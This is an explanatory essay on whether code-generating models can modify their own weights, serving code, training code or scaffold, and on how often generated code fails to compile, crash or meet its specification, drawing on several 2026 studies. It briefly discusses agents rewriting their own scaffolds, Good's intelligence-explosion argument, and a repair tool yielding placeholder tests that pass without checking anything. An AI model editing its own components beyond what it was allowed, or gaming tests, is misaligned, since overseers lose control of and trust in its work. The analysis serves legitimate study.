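# Can code-generating models modify their own code, and how far is code-like text from a working program?

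## What is a code-generating model, and which parts of it are its own code?

A code-generating model is a language model that outputs program text. Most large language models now do this, because their developers train them on source code as well as ordinary prose. Programmers use them for tasks ranging from writing a single function to making repairs across a whole codebase. A model is also a set of files on a computer. Some of the files are programs, but most of the data is numbers. The model could in principle write changes to those files, but whether it can "modify its own code" depends largely on which files are meant.

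### How a model writes a program

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. ACM Queue, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, contrasts this with training, where the hardware can process every position of a known text at once. Generation has to go one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole program of n tokens is then a product:

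P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the texts in the training data become more probable.

Nothing in this loop runs the program. When a model writes a line of code that divides one number by another, it produces text that is likely to come next, without doing the division. Developers add execution in other ways, for instance by rewarding a model during a later stage of training when its code passes tests, or by letting it run commands while it works. Even then, the model's output is text, which changes no file until other software saves or executes it.

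To see what lies between text and a working program, take a Python function meant to average a list of numbers:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can run, and checks that the text follows the rules of the language. Python does a lighter version of this when it loads a file. If the colon at the end of the first line is missing, loading fails and none of the program runs. Compilers for languages such as C or Rust catch more errors before the program runs, including misspelt names and values of the wrong type. An error that stops the translation is called a compile error.

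The function above loads without trouble but crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero, which is a runtime error. If the second line ended in `len(numbers) - 1`, the program would run to the end on the list 2, 4, 6 but return 3 instead of 4, because Python divides before it subtracts. This is a logic error, and it produces no error message when the program is compiled or run. It can be caught by a test, a small program that calls the function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. The original function would pass a test on 2, 4, 6 and still crash on an empty list.

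### The layers of a model

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to examine because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, published its data, training code and intermediate versions as well as its weights. Most developers of "open" models publish only the weights, which Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls a "shallow snapshot" of the training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pieces fit together.

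The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion weights. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Ai2 used in training, each weight takes two bytes, so together they take up about 64 gigabytes. The smaller size, with 7 billion weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes. Training, rather than a person, set the weights' values. It started from random values and adjusted them after each batch of about 8 million tokens. The first stage alone covered 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to nearly 700,000 rounds of adjustment. Changing the weights can alter the model's response to any input, and the weights have no comments explaining what each one is for.

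The program that turns weights into text is short by comparison. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single file of 200 lines of Python that both trains and runs a small language model. In *microgpt*, Karpathy writes, "Everything else is just efficiency." His model has 4,192 weights and generates plausible new names. Olmo 3 has more than seven million times as many weights, and running a model that large efficiently takes a lot of engineering, because the serving software has to spread the arithmetic over graphics processors (GPUs) and answer many users at once. Correct edits to this software mostly change speed and cost, but a bug can spoil every answer the model gives.

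The training code produces the weights. For Olmo 3 it consists mainly of OLMo-core, which handles the long first phase and is built on the Python library PyTorch, and Open Instruct, which handles the later stages, together with tools that clean the text and remove duplicates. Codebases of this kind usually run to tens of thousands of lines. The training data are far larger. Ai2 assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, and at the usual rate of about four characters per token, the mix is more than 20 terabytes of text. Editing the training code or data, for example to change the share of source code in the mix, has no effect on the existing model and changes the next one only through another training run. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs and cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

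The outermost layer is the scaffold, the ordinary software that calls the model. It includes prompts, tools, memory files and the loop that connects them. A scaffold turns a model into a coding agent, which can open and edit files, run the compiler and receive error messages as further text. A bare scaffold can be about a hundred lines of Python, while commercial ones are far larger. Much of any scaffold is instructions in plain English. Editing the scaffold changes what the model receives and what its output can do, but not the model's weights.

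| Layer | Mostly written in | When an edit takes effect | Who can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No language; arrays of numbers | When a computer next loads the file | The developer, through training; for open models, anyone with a copy |
| Program that runs the weights | Python, C++ and GPU code | When the service restarts | Whoever hosts the model |
| Training code and data | Python; collected text | After the next training run | The developer's engineers |
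| Scaffold | Python or TypeScript; English | At the next start, sometimes the next step | The product's developers, its users and often the agent itself |

An agent with permission to edit files can often edit its own scaffold, because the scaffold's files are on the machine where it works. A hosted model's weights are on servers the agent can't access, and the serving program only reads them. A developer can change these permissions. A laboratory that uses its own model to work on its training code gives that model write access to another layer, usually with an engineer reviewing the changes.

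### Why "its own code" is ambiguous

In a hand-written program, the source code determines the behaviour. To make a payroll program round differently, a programmer changes the line that does the rounding. The program that runs Olmo 3 has no such line for changing how the model writes code. Whether the model writes a correct sorting function or omits a bracket depends on its weights. With different weights, the same few hundred lines of arithmetic would run a model that is much better or much worse at programming.

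Ai2's models suggest how much a model's coding ability depends on its data and training recipe. Olmo 3 closely follows the design of its predecessor, OLMo 2, with largely the same settings apart from a longer context window and some engineering to make that window practical. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests, Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 29.4 for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 and 65.8 for Olmo 3 at the same size, both before the later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but the new data and training recipe are a much more likely source of so large a gain than the small changes in design.

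People often settle the ambiguity by calling the training code and data the "source" and the weights the "compiled program". The analogy is partly right, because weights follow from code and data roughly as a runnable program follows from its source. But a compiler preserves a meaning that a programmer wrote down, usually in seconds or minutes, whereas training took Ai2 eight weeks and produced behaviour that nobody had specified line by line. Developers can also change the weights without going back to the source. After the first release, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning (training by reward) for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. At the same price per GPU-hour, that is roughly $226,000, under a tenth of the cost of the original run.

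So a demonstration that a model can edit one layer is little evidence that it can edit the others. Some agents rewrite their scaffolds and some models produce updates to their own weights, and both can be called "self-modifying". Rewriting a scaffold may take a few seconds of computing, while changing the weights requires some form of training or direct edits to the numbers.

### What counts as self-modification

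Coding agents edit programs all day without changing themselves. To draw the line, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey from August 2026, write the agent at adaptation round t as three components:

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

S stands for assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H for architecture (the control software, the workflow and any division of labour among agents) and θ for the weights. S and H make up the scaffold. Each task produces an artifact z, such as a patch to a user's program, along with a record τ of the agent's actions and feedback f, such as test results. An update mechanism U uses the current agent Aₜ, the record and the feedback to propose a changed agent, U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ). If the proposal passes whatever check is in place, it becomes Aₜ₊₁. Otherwise the agent stays the same.

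Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a company's billing software, failing the tests twice before it gets the patch right. Only z has changed, so the agent starts the next task the same as before. If it also saves a note to run the database set-up before the tests, and the scaffold loads that note in later sessions, then S has changed by one sentence. An agent working for the project that maintains its own scaffold might also fix a bug in the scaffold's code. That fix would become a self-modification only when a person or a script installed the new version.

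Zhou and colleagues set four conditions for a "self-evolving coding agent". The change must affect an identifiable component of the agent; the system must generate it from its own coding experience; later work must actually use it; and that use must improve the agent's capability, reliability or efficiency. On the first condition they exclude AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching out better algorithms, in so far as it optimises programs for a task and leaves the searching system alone. The fourth condition is a matter of measurement, which they express as an expected gain:

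ΔJₜ = E[ s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B) ]

where s is the score on a task q, B is a computing budget that both versions share, and the average runs over the tasks for which the change is meant to help. The shared budget matters because an agent that gets more attempts will often score higher without having become any better.

Self-modification is a wider term than self-evolution. It means a lasting change, for better or worse, that a system makes to its own scaffold, its training or serving code, or its weights. The definition doesn't require improvement because whether improvement follows is in dispute. It includes training code because a model that edits the program that will train its successor is an important case, and the survey's three components have no obvious place for that code, which belongs more naturally to the update mechanism U than to the agent.

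Research so far has concentrated on the layers that are easy to write to. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classify by main target in their survey, 51 change assets, 43 change architecture and 14 change weights. They warn that these numbers describe research activity and don't show which approach works best.

### Turing and Good

The idea of a program that modifies its own code is about as old as the computer that keeps its program in memory. Such a machine stores instructions in the same form as data, so a running program can change them. Alan Turing, who was then designing one, the Automatic Computing Engine, discussed this possibility before the London Mathematical Society in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (published in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). In his first, simpler example, the machine calculates a quantity and adds it to an instruction, so that it does something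 different when it next reaches that point. He then suggested that a machine might start with programs, which he called instruction tables, that could occasionally modify those same tables. After running for some time, its instructions might have changed "out of all recognition" while it still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its builders had wanted, but much more efficiently.

Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He told his audience that letting it "alter its own instructions" provided a mechanism, but one that "does not get us very far". The caveat holds up well, because write access to a program does not provide a way to identify which changes would improve it. Turing also did not expect a machine to build up many instruction tables unaided, since no human being adds much to the body of knowledge either.

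The statistician I. J. Good argued for expecting much more. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The machine's ability to design better machines follows almost directly from the definition. But an explosion also requires each generation to find improvements large enough to keep the process going, which the definition does not guarantee. Good's argument also assumes a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it has little bearing on a system that writes some programs well and others badly, or that can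 edit only one layer of itself.

The more immediate difficulty for such a system is that a self-modification is a program, or the product of one, and has to work. A missing colon in an edit to the scaffold can stop the agent from starting, which leaves it unable to repair the mistake. A logic error in training code may be more expensive, since the run can go on for weeks and produce a damaged model. We therefore need to know how often a model's code works before asking how far the model could improve itself.

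## What separates text that looks like code from a program that works?

A program works if it meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Generated text must pass several stages before that, each with different ways to detect a failure. A two-line function can illustrate all of these stages.

### The stages of correctness

The median of a list is its middle value once the list is in order. If the list has an even number of items, it is the average of the two middle values. A model asked for a Python function that computes the median might write:

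```
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

Here `sorted(xs)` puts the list in order, `len(xs)//2` halves the list's length and rounds down, and the square brackets pick out the item at that position, counting from zero.

The text must first parse, meaning that it follows the language's grammar. Next, every name must refer to something that exists, and every operation must receive a value of a type it can handle. In a language such as C or Java, code that gets this far will usually compile. The program must then finish without crashing and within the time available. After that, it must pass the given tests. Finally, it must meet the full specification, including on untested inputs.

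The function above parses and runs, and it correctly returns 2 for the list [3, 1, 2]. It would pass any set of tests that used only lists of odd length. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5, and on an empty list it crashes, because an empty list has no item at position zero. Small changes to its second line produce failures at the earlier stages:

| Second line of the function | What happens | Stage at which it fails |
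|---|---|---|
| `return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2` | The last bracket is missing, so Python refuses to load the file | Parsing |
| `return sort(xs)[len(xs)//2]` | Python has no built-in function called `sort` | Names |
| `return sorted(xs)[len(xs)/2]` | A single slash gives 2.0 where the list needs the whole number 2 | Types |
| `return sorted(xs)[len(xs)]` | The position is one past the end of the list | Running |
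| `return xs[len(xs)//2]` | Without sorting, it returns 1 for [3, 1, 2] | Given tests |
| `return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` | It returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] | Full specification |

Python checks names and types only when it runs the line that uses them, so the second and third variants load without an error and crash when something calls the function. A Rust compiler would catch both mistakes before the program runs. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. For one model, the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, about 1% of Python solutions and 42% of Rust solutions failed to compile. Part of this gap arises because Python reports a missing import as a crash rather than a compile error.

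The researchers also read about 30 failed programs of each kind and found examples at every stage. One C++ program used a library feature without including the file that defines it, and a Java method referred to a constant that existed only inside another method. Another program compiled but crashed when it tried to reserve space for about five billion entries. One ran out of time because it checked every possible triple of numbers when a short calculation would have given the count. The subtlest failure was in a program meant to check whether √a + √b is less than √c. It computed the square roots with ordinary decimal arithmetic, which works for most inputs but gave the wrong answer when the two sides were almost equal.

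At the last stage, whether a program is correct depends on its specification, so you can't judge it from its text alone. Python's standard library has a function, `median_high`, that is meant to return the larger of the two middle values. The faulty median function above is a correct implementation of `median_high` for any non-empty list.

### Why likely text often fails

A language model can learn what code looks like well before it learns to write working programs. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models, on 474 megabytes of C code from the Linux repository. The networks had about 10 million weights and produced text one character at a time. Their output had comments, sensible indentation and correctly matched brackets, and sometimes began a new file with the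 GNU software licence. It also used variables that did not exist, declared others that it never used, returned values from functions declared to return nothing, and in one line checked whether a variable was equal to itself. Karpathy wrote that he didn't think the code would compile.

The network had mostly learned the first stage and was failing at the second. Karpathy attributed a common type of mistake to the distance between pieces of text that have to agree. A return statement has to match a declaration many lines earlier, whereas a closing bracket usually depends on text nearby. A network he trained on a mathematics textbook written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, made the same type of mistake when it opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. Larger and better networks made such mistakes less often.

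A more basic difficulty remains at any scale, because training minimizes a quantity, called the loss, that doesn't depend on what a program does when it runs. Each token adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability the model gave that token, so lowering the loss makes the training texts more probable. Giving a probability of 0.6 to the correct `//` in the median function adds the same amount to the loss as giving 0.6 to a word in a comment, although the wrong token in place of `//` crashes the program and a wrong word in the comment has no effect on it.

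The training text also contains errors, and a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce them as often as programmers make them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this in Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model, which makes sense if buggy code on GitHub tends to be followed by more buggy code, because a better predictor will pick up that pattern more reliably.

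Predicting text can still teach a model something about how programs behave. Someone guessing the next line of a working program does better if they understand what the program is doing, and so does a model, so training favours that understanding. Codex learned by predicting the next token, as its predecessor GPT-3 had done, and it wrote many working functions where GPT-3 wrote none. But training encourages this understanding only indirectly. The effect is strongest where correct code is common in the data and an error would look unusual, and weak where the wrong version looks as natural as the right one, as with the median of an even-length list.

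### From comparing text to running the code

For years researchers judged generated code much as they judged machine translation, by comparing it with a reference answer. A common measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of tokens the two texts share. This works fairly well for translation because a sentence with one odd word is usually still understandable, but one wrong token can break a program. Suppose the reference solution finds a median by averaging the two middle values with the line `return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2`. Changing the minus sign to a plus leaves 15 of the 16 tokens unchanged but makes the answer wrong. The line `return statistics.median(xs)`, which calls Python's own library, is correct but shares little with the reference beyond the word `return` and a pair of parentheses.

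Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's solutions and compared the scores of correct and wrong solutions to each problem. The two distributions overlapped substantially. Wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones, so a rise in BLEU doesn't necessarily mean that more programs work.

They instead ran the code. A few earlier projects had done so, but Chen and colleagues made it standard practice with HumanEval, the benchmark on which Olmo 3 scored 65.8. It has 164 problems, each with the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. They found more than ten public repositories of answers to problems from one popular contest site. They ran the generated programs in a sandbox, which isolates faulty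 or malicious programs from the rest of the computer.

GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass. Single-attempt scores rose quickly with later models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0% for a later Codex model and 69.5% for a version of Meta's Code Llama with 34 billion weights.

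The same experiments tested how well a model's own probabilities identify working code. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on functions known to be correct, which raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt to 37.7%. They then drew 100 solutions per problem. Choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token, in effect the most typical-looking one, solved 44.5% of problems, while using the tests to choose solved 77.5%. The model's probabilities are therefore somewhat useful for finding correct code, but for many problems the model had written a working program and ranked a broken one above it.

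### Measuring success over several attempts

The usual score for such experiments is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Generating only k programs and checking whether any pass gives a noisy estimate, so researchers generate a larger number, n, and count how many pass. They then calculate the probability that k programs chosen at random from the n would include at least one that passes.

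There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. If all k are failures, they must come from the n − c programs that failed, which leaves C(n − c, k) ways. The share of choices with no passing program is the second number divided by the first, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs fail, every set of k programs includes at least one that passes, so the problem's score is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

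If 5 of 20 programs pass and k = 5, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose five programs, and C(15, 5) = 3,003 of them contain only failures. The estimated probability that at least one of the five passes is therefore 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81. Using the 25% pass rate to calculate 1 − 0.75⁵ gives a lower figure, about 0.76, because it treats each program as if it were returned to the pool after being drawn, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

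The first formula is unbiased, meaning that it's right on average. If each program passes independently with probability p, all the programs in a given set of k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The ratio in the formula is the share of such sets in which every program failed, so its average is also (1 − p)ᵏ. The shortcut is too low on average. With p = 0.5 and two programs, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Zero, one or two programs pass with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 or 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625, while the first formula gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages to 0.75.

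Extra attempts raise pass@k much less than the single-attempt score suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem per attempt, ten attempts would solve about 97% of them, but the actual figure was 46.8%. One of the paper's example problems had a success rate of 0.9 per attempt, and another 0.005. A high pass@100 is also useful only if there is a way to pick out a program that works. An agent installing one edit to its own scaffold gains nothing from 99 alternatives unless it has a check that can identify a working one.

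### Do small errors add up?

According to a well-known argument, generated programs must become unreliable as they grow. If each line has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 100-line program has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of having no errors. For a 1,000-line program, the chance is about 0.004%, and each line would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for the program to have an even chance of being error-free.

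Codex did show this kind of decline. Chen and colleagues created tasks by chaining simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They point out that a human programmer who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number.

But the calculation depends on more than the 99%. By the rules of probability, the chance that the whole program is right is exactly

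P(line 1 right) × P(line 2 right | line 1 right) × … × P(line n right | all earlier lines right)

This needs no assumption of independence. The argument's weak point is its assumption that each of these factors equals the average reliability of a line. If a model has written 50 correct lines, it has probably interpreted the task correctly, and the 51st line is more likely to be correct than the average line. Suppose that 90% of a model's programs are perfect and the other 10% have errors in a tenth of their lines. The average line is still 99% reliable, yet 90% of the programs work. For 100-line programs, an average of 99% is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99%. The rate is 0% if every program has exactly one bad line, and 99% if all the errors fall in one program out of a hundred.

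Errors are likely to cluster. The Codex scores over several attempts suggest that failures concentrate on hard problems, and the experiment with buggy prompts suggests that one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more programs have no errors and that the faulty ones have more errors each.

The other reply is that a model's first draft doesn't have to work, just as programmers don't expect theirs to. If checks catch nine in ten of the faulty lines and the repairs add no new faults, reliability per line rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 100-line program works about 90% of the time even with independent errors. I think this reply matters more in practice, but it depends on the checks finding the faults. Nothing locates a line that returns 3 instead of 2.5 the way a compiler locates a missing bracket.

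### What changes when a model corrects its code

*PROBE* tests whether models can correct their own programs and measures how closely those programs resemble human solutions. When a program failed, Nogueira and colleagues told the model how it had failed and let it try again, up to twice. They measured correctness with tests and similarity with CodeBLEU, a successor to BLEU designed for code. CodeBLEU gives 20% of its weight to shared runs of tokens, 40% to grammatical structure and 40% to how values flow between variables. The researchers compared each program with at least three human solutions, often many more, and kept the highest similarity score.

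Feedback raised pass@1 by 0.05 on average across the models and languages, while the similarity scores hardly changed. The typical repair was small, such as adding a missing import, and had little effect on the structure that CodeBLEU compares, but such an edit can make a program that does nothing pass every test.

Most of the gain came from the early stages. The share of programs that failed to compile fell by 0.04, timeouts fell by 0.02 and crashes by 0.01, while the share of test runs with wrong output rose by 0.01. In Rust, compile failures fell by 0.08 and wrong outputs rose by 0.03, which suggests that some repaired programs compiled but then failed the tests. This pattern arose partly because a model whose program did not compile received the compiler's error message, while a model whose program gave wrong answers was told only that it had failed the tests, without the input or the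 expected output. So the experiment probably understates how well models could fix logic errors with more informative feedback. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best of 2026, so the size of the gain may differ for newer models.

The stronger models in the study generally scored higher on both similarity and the share of tests passed, and both scores fell as the problems became harder. But the two measures sometimes ranked models differently. In Python, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 scored higher on similarity than the code-specialised version of the same size (0.49 against 0.46) but passed a smaller share of the tests (38% against 44%). CodeBLEU also penalises correct solutions that take an unusual approach, a particular drawback when the aim is to find improvements that no person has written yet.

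### Why no checker can settle the matter

No program can tell, for every program it reads, whether that program is correct. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as returning the median of every list of numbers. For any such property, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

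No program can correctly decide, for every function, whether it computes the median. For any program Q, we can write a function that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, returns the median of the function's input. This function is correct exactly when Q finishes, so we could use a perfect checker of median functions to determine whether any program finishes. That is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general, as follows from work Turing published in 1936.

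The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct, which is quite easy for a short median function. It also allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know", or that reject some good programs in order to exclude a class of bad ones, as compilers with strict type rules do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states, though far too many for anyone to go through.

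The two practical ways to check that a program works are tests and proofs. Tests only sample the program's behaviour. There are 2³²⁰ possible lists of ten 32-bit whole numbers, and a test suite might try a dozen. Well-chosen tests catch many more faults than that ratio suggests. For example, a single even-length list exposes the fault in the median function.

A proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose an engineer specifies the median of a non-empty list as an item for which at least half the list is no larger and at least half is no smaller. The original function satisfies this reasonable-sounding specification. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, and three of the four items are no larger than 3 while two are no smaller. The proof would succeed even though the correct median is 2.5.

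For a system that edits itself, writing the specification may be harder than proving that a change meets it. An engineer can state fairly precisely what a scaffold's file-reading routine should do. Being "better at programming" has no comparable definition, so developers estimate improvement by running the agent on a sample of tasks.

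## How often does generated code fail to compile or run?

Compile errors and crashes are the easiest failures to count, because a computer can detect them without a description of what the program is for. Studies from 2026 give very different rates for first attempts. One model's C++ programs failed to compile about 1% of the time, while another model's plug-ins for an Android code checker failed about 75% of the time. The rate depends on the model, the language and the libraries the code has to use.

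### A count of 86,726 failures

The largest count comes from *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed during testing. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust while attempting the 1,651 contest problems from *PROBE*. Six of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the seventh is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. For each problem and language, a model wrote five solutions from a plain prompt and five from a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning before the code. The researchers left out timeouts and wrong answers, because explaining those requires a judgement about what the program should have done.

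The paper gives counts of failures rather than rates. Its design implies 462,280 attempts. If the counts cover first attempts only, about 11% of the programs failed to compile and about 7% crashed. The table breaks the failures down by language, and the percentages in brackets are shares of each language's errors under the plain prompt.

| Language | Failed to compile | Most common compile error | Crashed | Most common crash |
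|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 6% | Mismatched types (43%) | 7% | Position outside a list (46%) |
| C++ | 9% | Missing import (57%) | 5% | Position outside a list (60%) |
| C | 11% | Missing import (36%) | 8% | Position outside a list (51%) |
| Rust | 20% | Mismatched types (43%) | 10% | Number too large for its type (44%) |

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini identify the cause of each failure by reading the program and its error message and choosing from a list of categories. Two experts had already labelled 600 examples by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of failure. The labels for crashes are less certain because the experts disagreed about them more often and GPT-4.1-mini tended to choose "out of bounds" when the error message showed only that the program had accessed memory it shouldn't. The "out of bounds"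 category is therefore probably somewhat too large.

Missing imports and mismatched types make up nearly two-thirds of the compile errors under the plain prompt. GPT-4.1-mini made the first kind of mistake in a C++ program that began roughly like this:

```
#include <iostream>
int main() {
    uint32_t a, b;
```

The type `uint32_t` is a whole number of 32 bits, and the program never includes `<cstdint>`, the file that defines it. A typical type error in Java applies an ordinary arithmetic sign to a `BigInteger`, a kind of number that needs a method call instead:

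```
BigInteger total = new BigInteger("100");
BigInteger rest = total % 7;
```

The most common crash looks like this loop, also in Java:

```
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    dp[i] = dp[i - 1] + dp[i - 2];
```

On the first pass `i` is 1, so the program asks for the item at position −1 and crashes.

These programs mostly parse, then fail on names and types. The list of categories has no entry for broken syntax, so a missing bracket would normally fall under "other", which holds less than 4% of the compile errors in every language. The classifier used "other" too rarely, but that category's true share is still likely to be small.

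Failures differ between languages partly because the languages have different rules. A C or C++ program has to import even the functions that print text, whereas Java and Rust make many common names available automatically. Rust also has strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory, and breaking them accounts for 17% of its compile errors. When a calculation produces a number too large for its type, Rust's debug mode stops the program, while C, C++ and Java usually carry on with a wrong number. The same mistake is therefore counted as a crash in Rust, but in Java it is counted as a wrong answer or not counted at all.

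### Differences between models and prompts

Nogueira and colleagues publish a breakdown by model for compile errors in C++ and for crashes in Java. Each model made 8,255 attempts per language with the plain prompt, which gives these rates:

| Model | Compile errors per 100 C++ programs | Crashes per 100 Java programs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.9 | 5.1 |
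| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.1 | 11.2 |

A program can contain several compile errors, so the share of C++ programs that failed is somewhat lower than the first column suggests.

Some of these errors look more like habits than gaps in ability. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compile errors in C++, 532 were missing imports, and a script that added the usual imports to every program would have prevented most of them. The newer gpt-oss-120b made that mistake once. Of the two Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion weights, the code-specialised version made 61% fewer compile errors, which suggests that extra training on code reduces them, but missing imports were just over half of each model's total.

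Chain-of-thought prompting reduced compile errors in C++ by 12%. Missing imports fell by about 1,400, but other errors, such as calls to undefined functions, rose by about 600. The number of crashes barely changed in Java, from 4,051 to 4,090, but may have risen in C++. The paper's totals imply 1,616 crashing C++ programs with the plain prompt and about 4,000 with chain-of-thought, if both figures were counted the same way.

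### When the generated program is a test

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, tested newer models on a different task, writing unit tests. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B wrote tests for 895 complicated Java functions from public code, using four methods. Two methods gave the models no feedback from running the tests, one gave a single round, and the fourth used Panta, a tool that runs the tests and attempts a repair.

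This produced 14,320 test files, of which 72.1% qualified for further analysis. The rest failed for several reasons:

- 10.0% didn't compile, most often because the test used a private part of a class or a name that didn't exist.
- 9.7% compiled but failed when run. About half of these crashed, and most of the others expected the wrong result. The researchers treated the original function as correct, so any disagreement counted against the test.
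- 7.5% were placeholders, whose only check was that true is true.
- 0.7% didn't fit any category.

Qwen3-Coder 30B wrote a quarter of the files but 58.6% of those excluded. It failed 65.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 17.5% for Gemma 4. About 85% of the other three models' files qualified.

Panta's results show how a repair step can distort these rates. None of its 3,580 files are counted as compile or execution failures, whereas with the other three methods about 13% failed to compile and another 13% failed when run. But 30% of Panta's files were placeholders, which compile and pass without testing anything. So a compile rate measured after repair is informative only if someone also checks that the program still does what it is supposed to do.

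### Are failures moving from syntax to logic?

A common view is that current models have largely mastered syntax and now fail mainly on logic. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 78% of the incorrect programs from modern code models contain logic errors.

The paper mainly presents a method for predicting from a model's internal activity whether its code is wrong. To develop it, the researchers had five models write Python solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, a similar benchmark, and ran the tests. Python raises an "assertion error" when a program's result in a test differs from the expected one. The researchers counted every program that ended this way as a logic error and put all other failures, from bad syntax to division by zero, in a second group. Logic errors made up between 63% of failures, for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval, and 91%, for Magicoder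 on MBPP. The average, weighted by the number of failed programs, was 78%.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024 and have about 7 billion weights each, so they are modern only compared with Codex. The paper's definition of a logic error is also broad. One of its examples is a function whose whole body is `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. The function counts as a logic error because it runs without crashing but returns the wrong result.

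A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that syntax and logic are separate skills. The researchers hid half of each HumanEval prompt, which describes what the program should do, from two of the models. CodeLlama 7B's share of correct programs fell from 25.9% to 15.0%, but its share of programs with valid syntax fell only from 92.0% to 90.3%.

Studies of newer models don't show a general shift towards logic errors. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) covers programs that five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, wrote for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machinery. Of 6,020 results, 8.65% failed to compile, 0.03% compiled but then failed to load or crashed, and 12.39% ran but made the machine behave wrongly. When the researchers asked for the program without using any further method, 9.7% failed to compile and 10.4% ran but made the machine behave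 wrongly.

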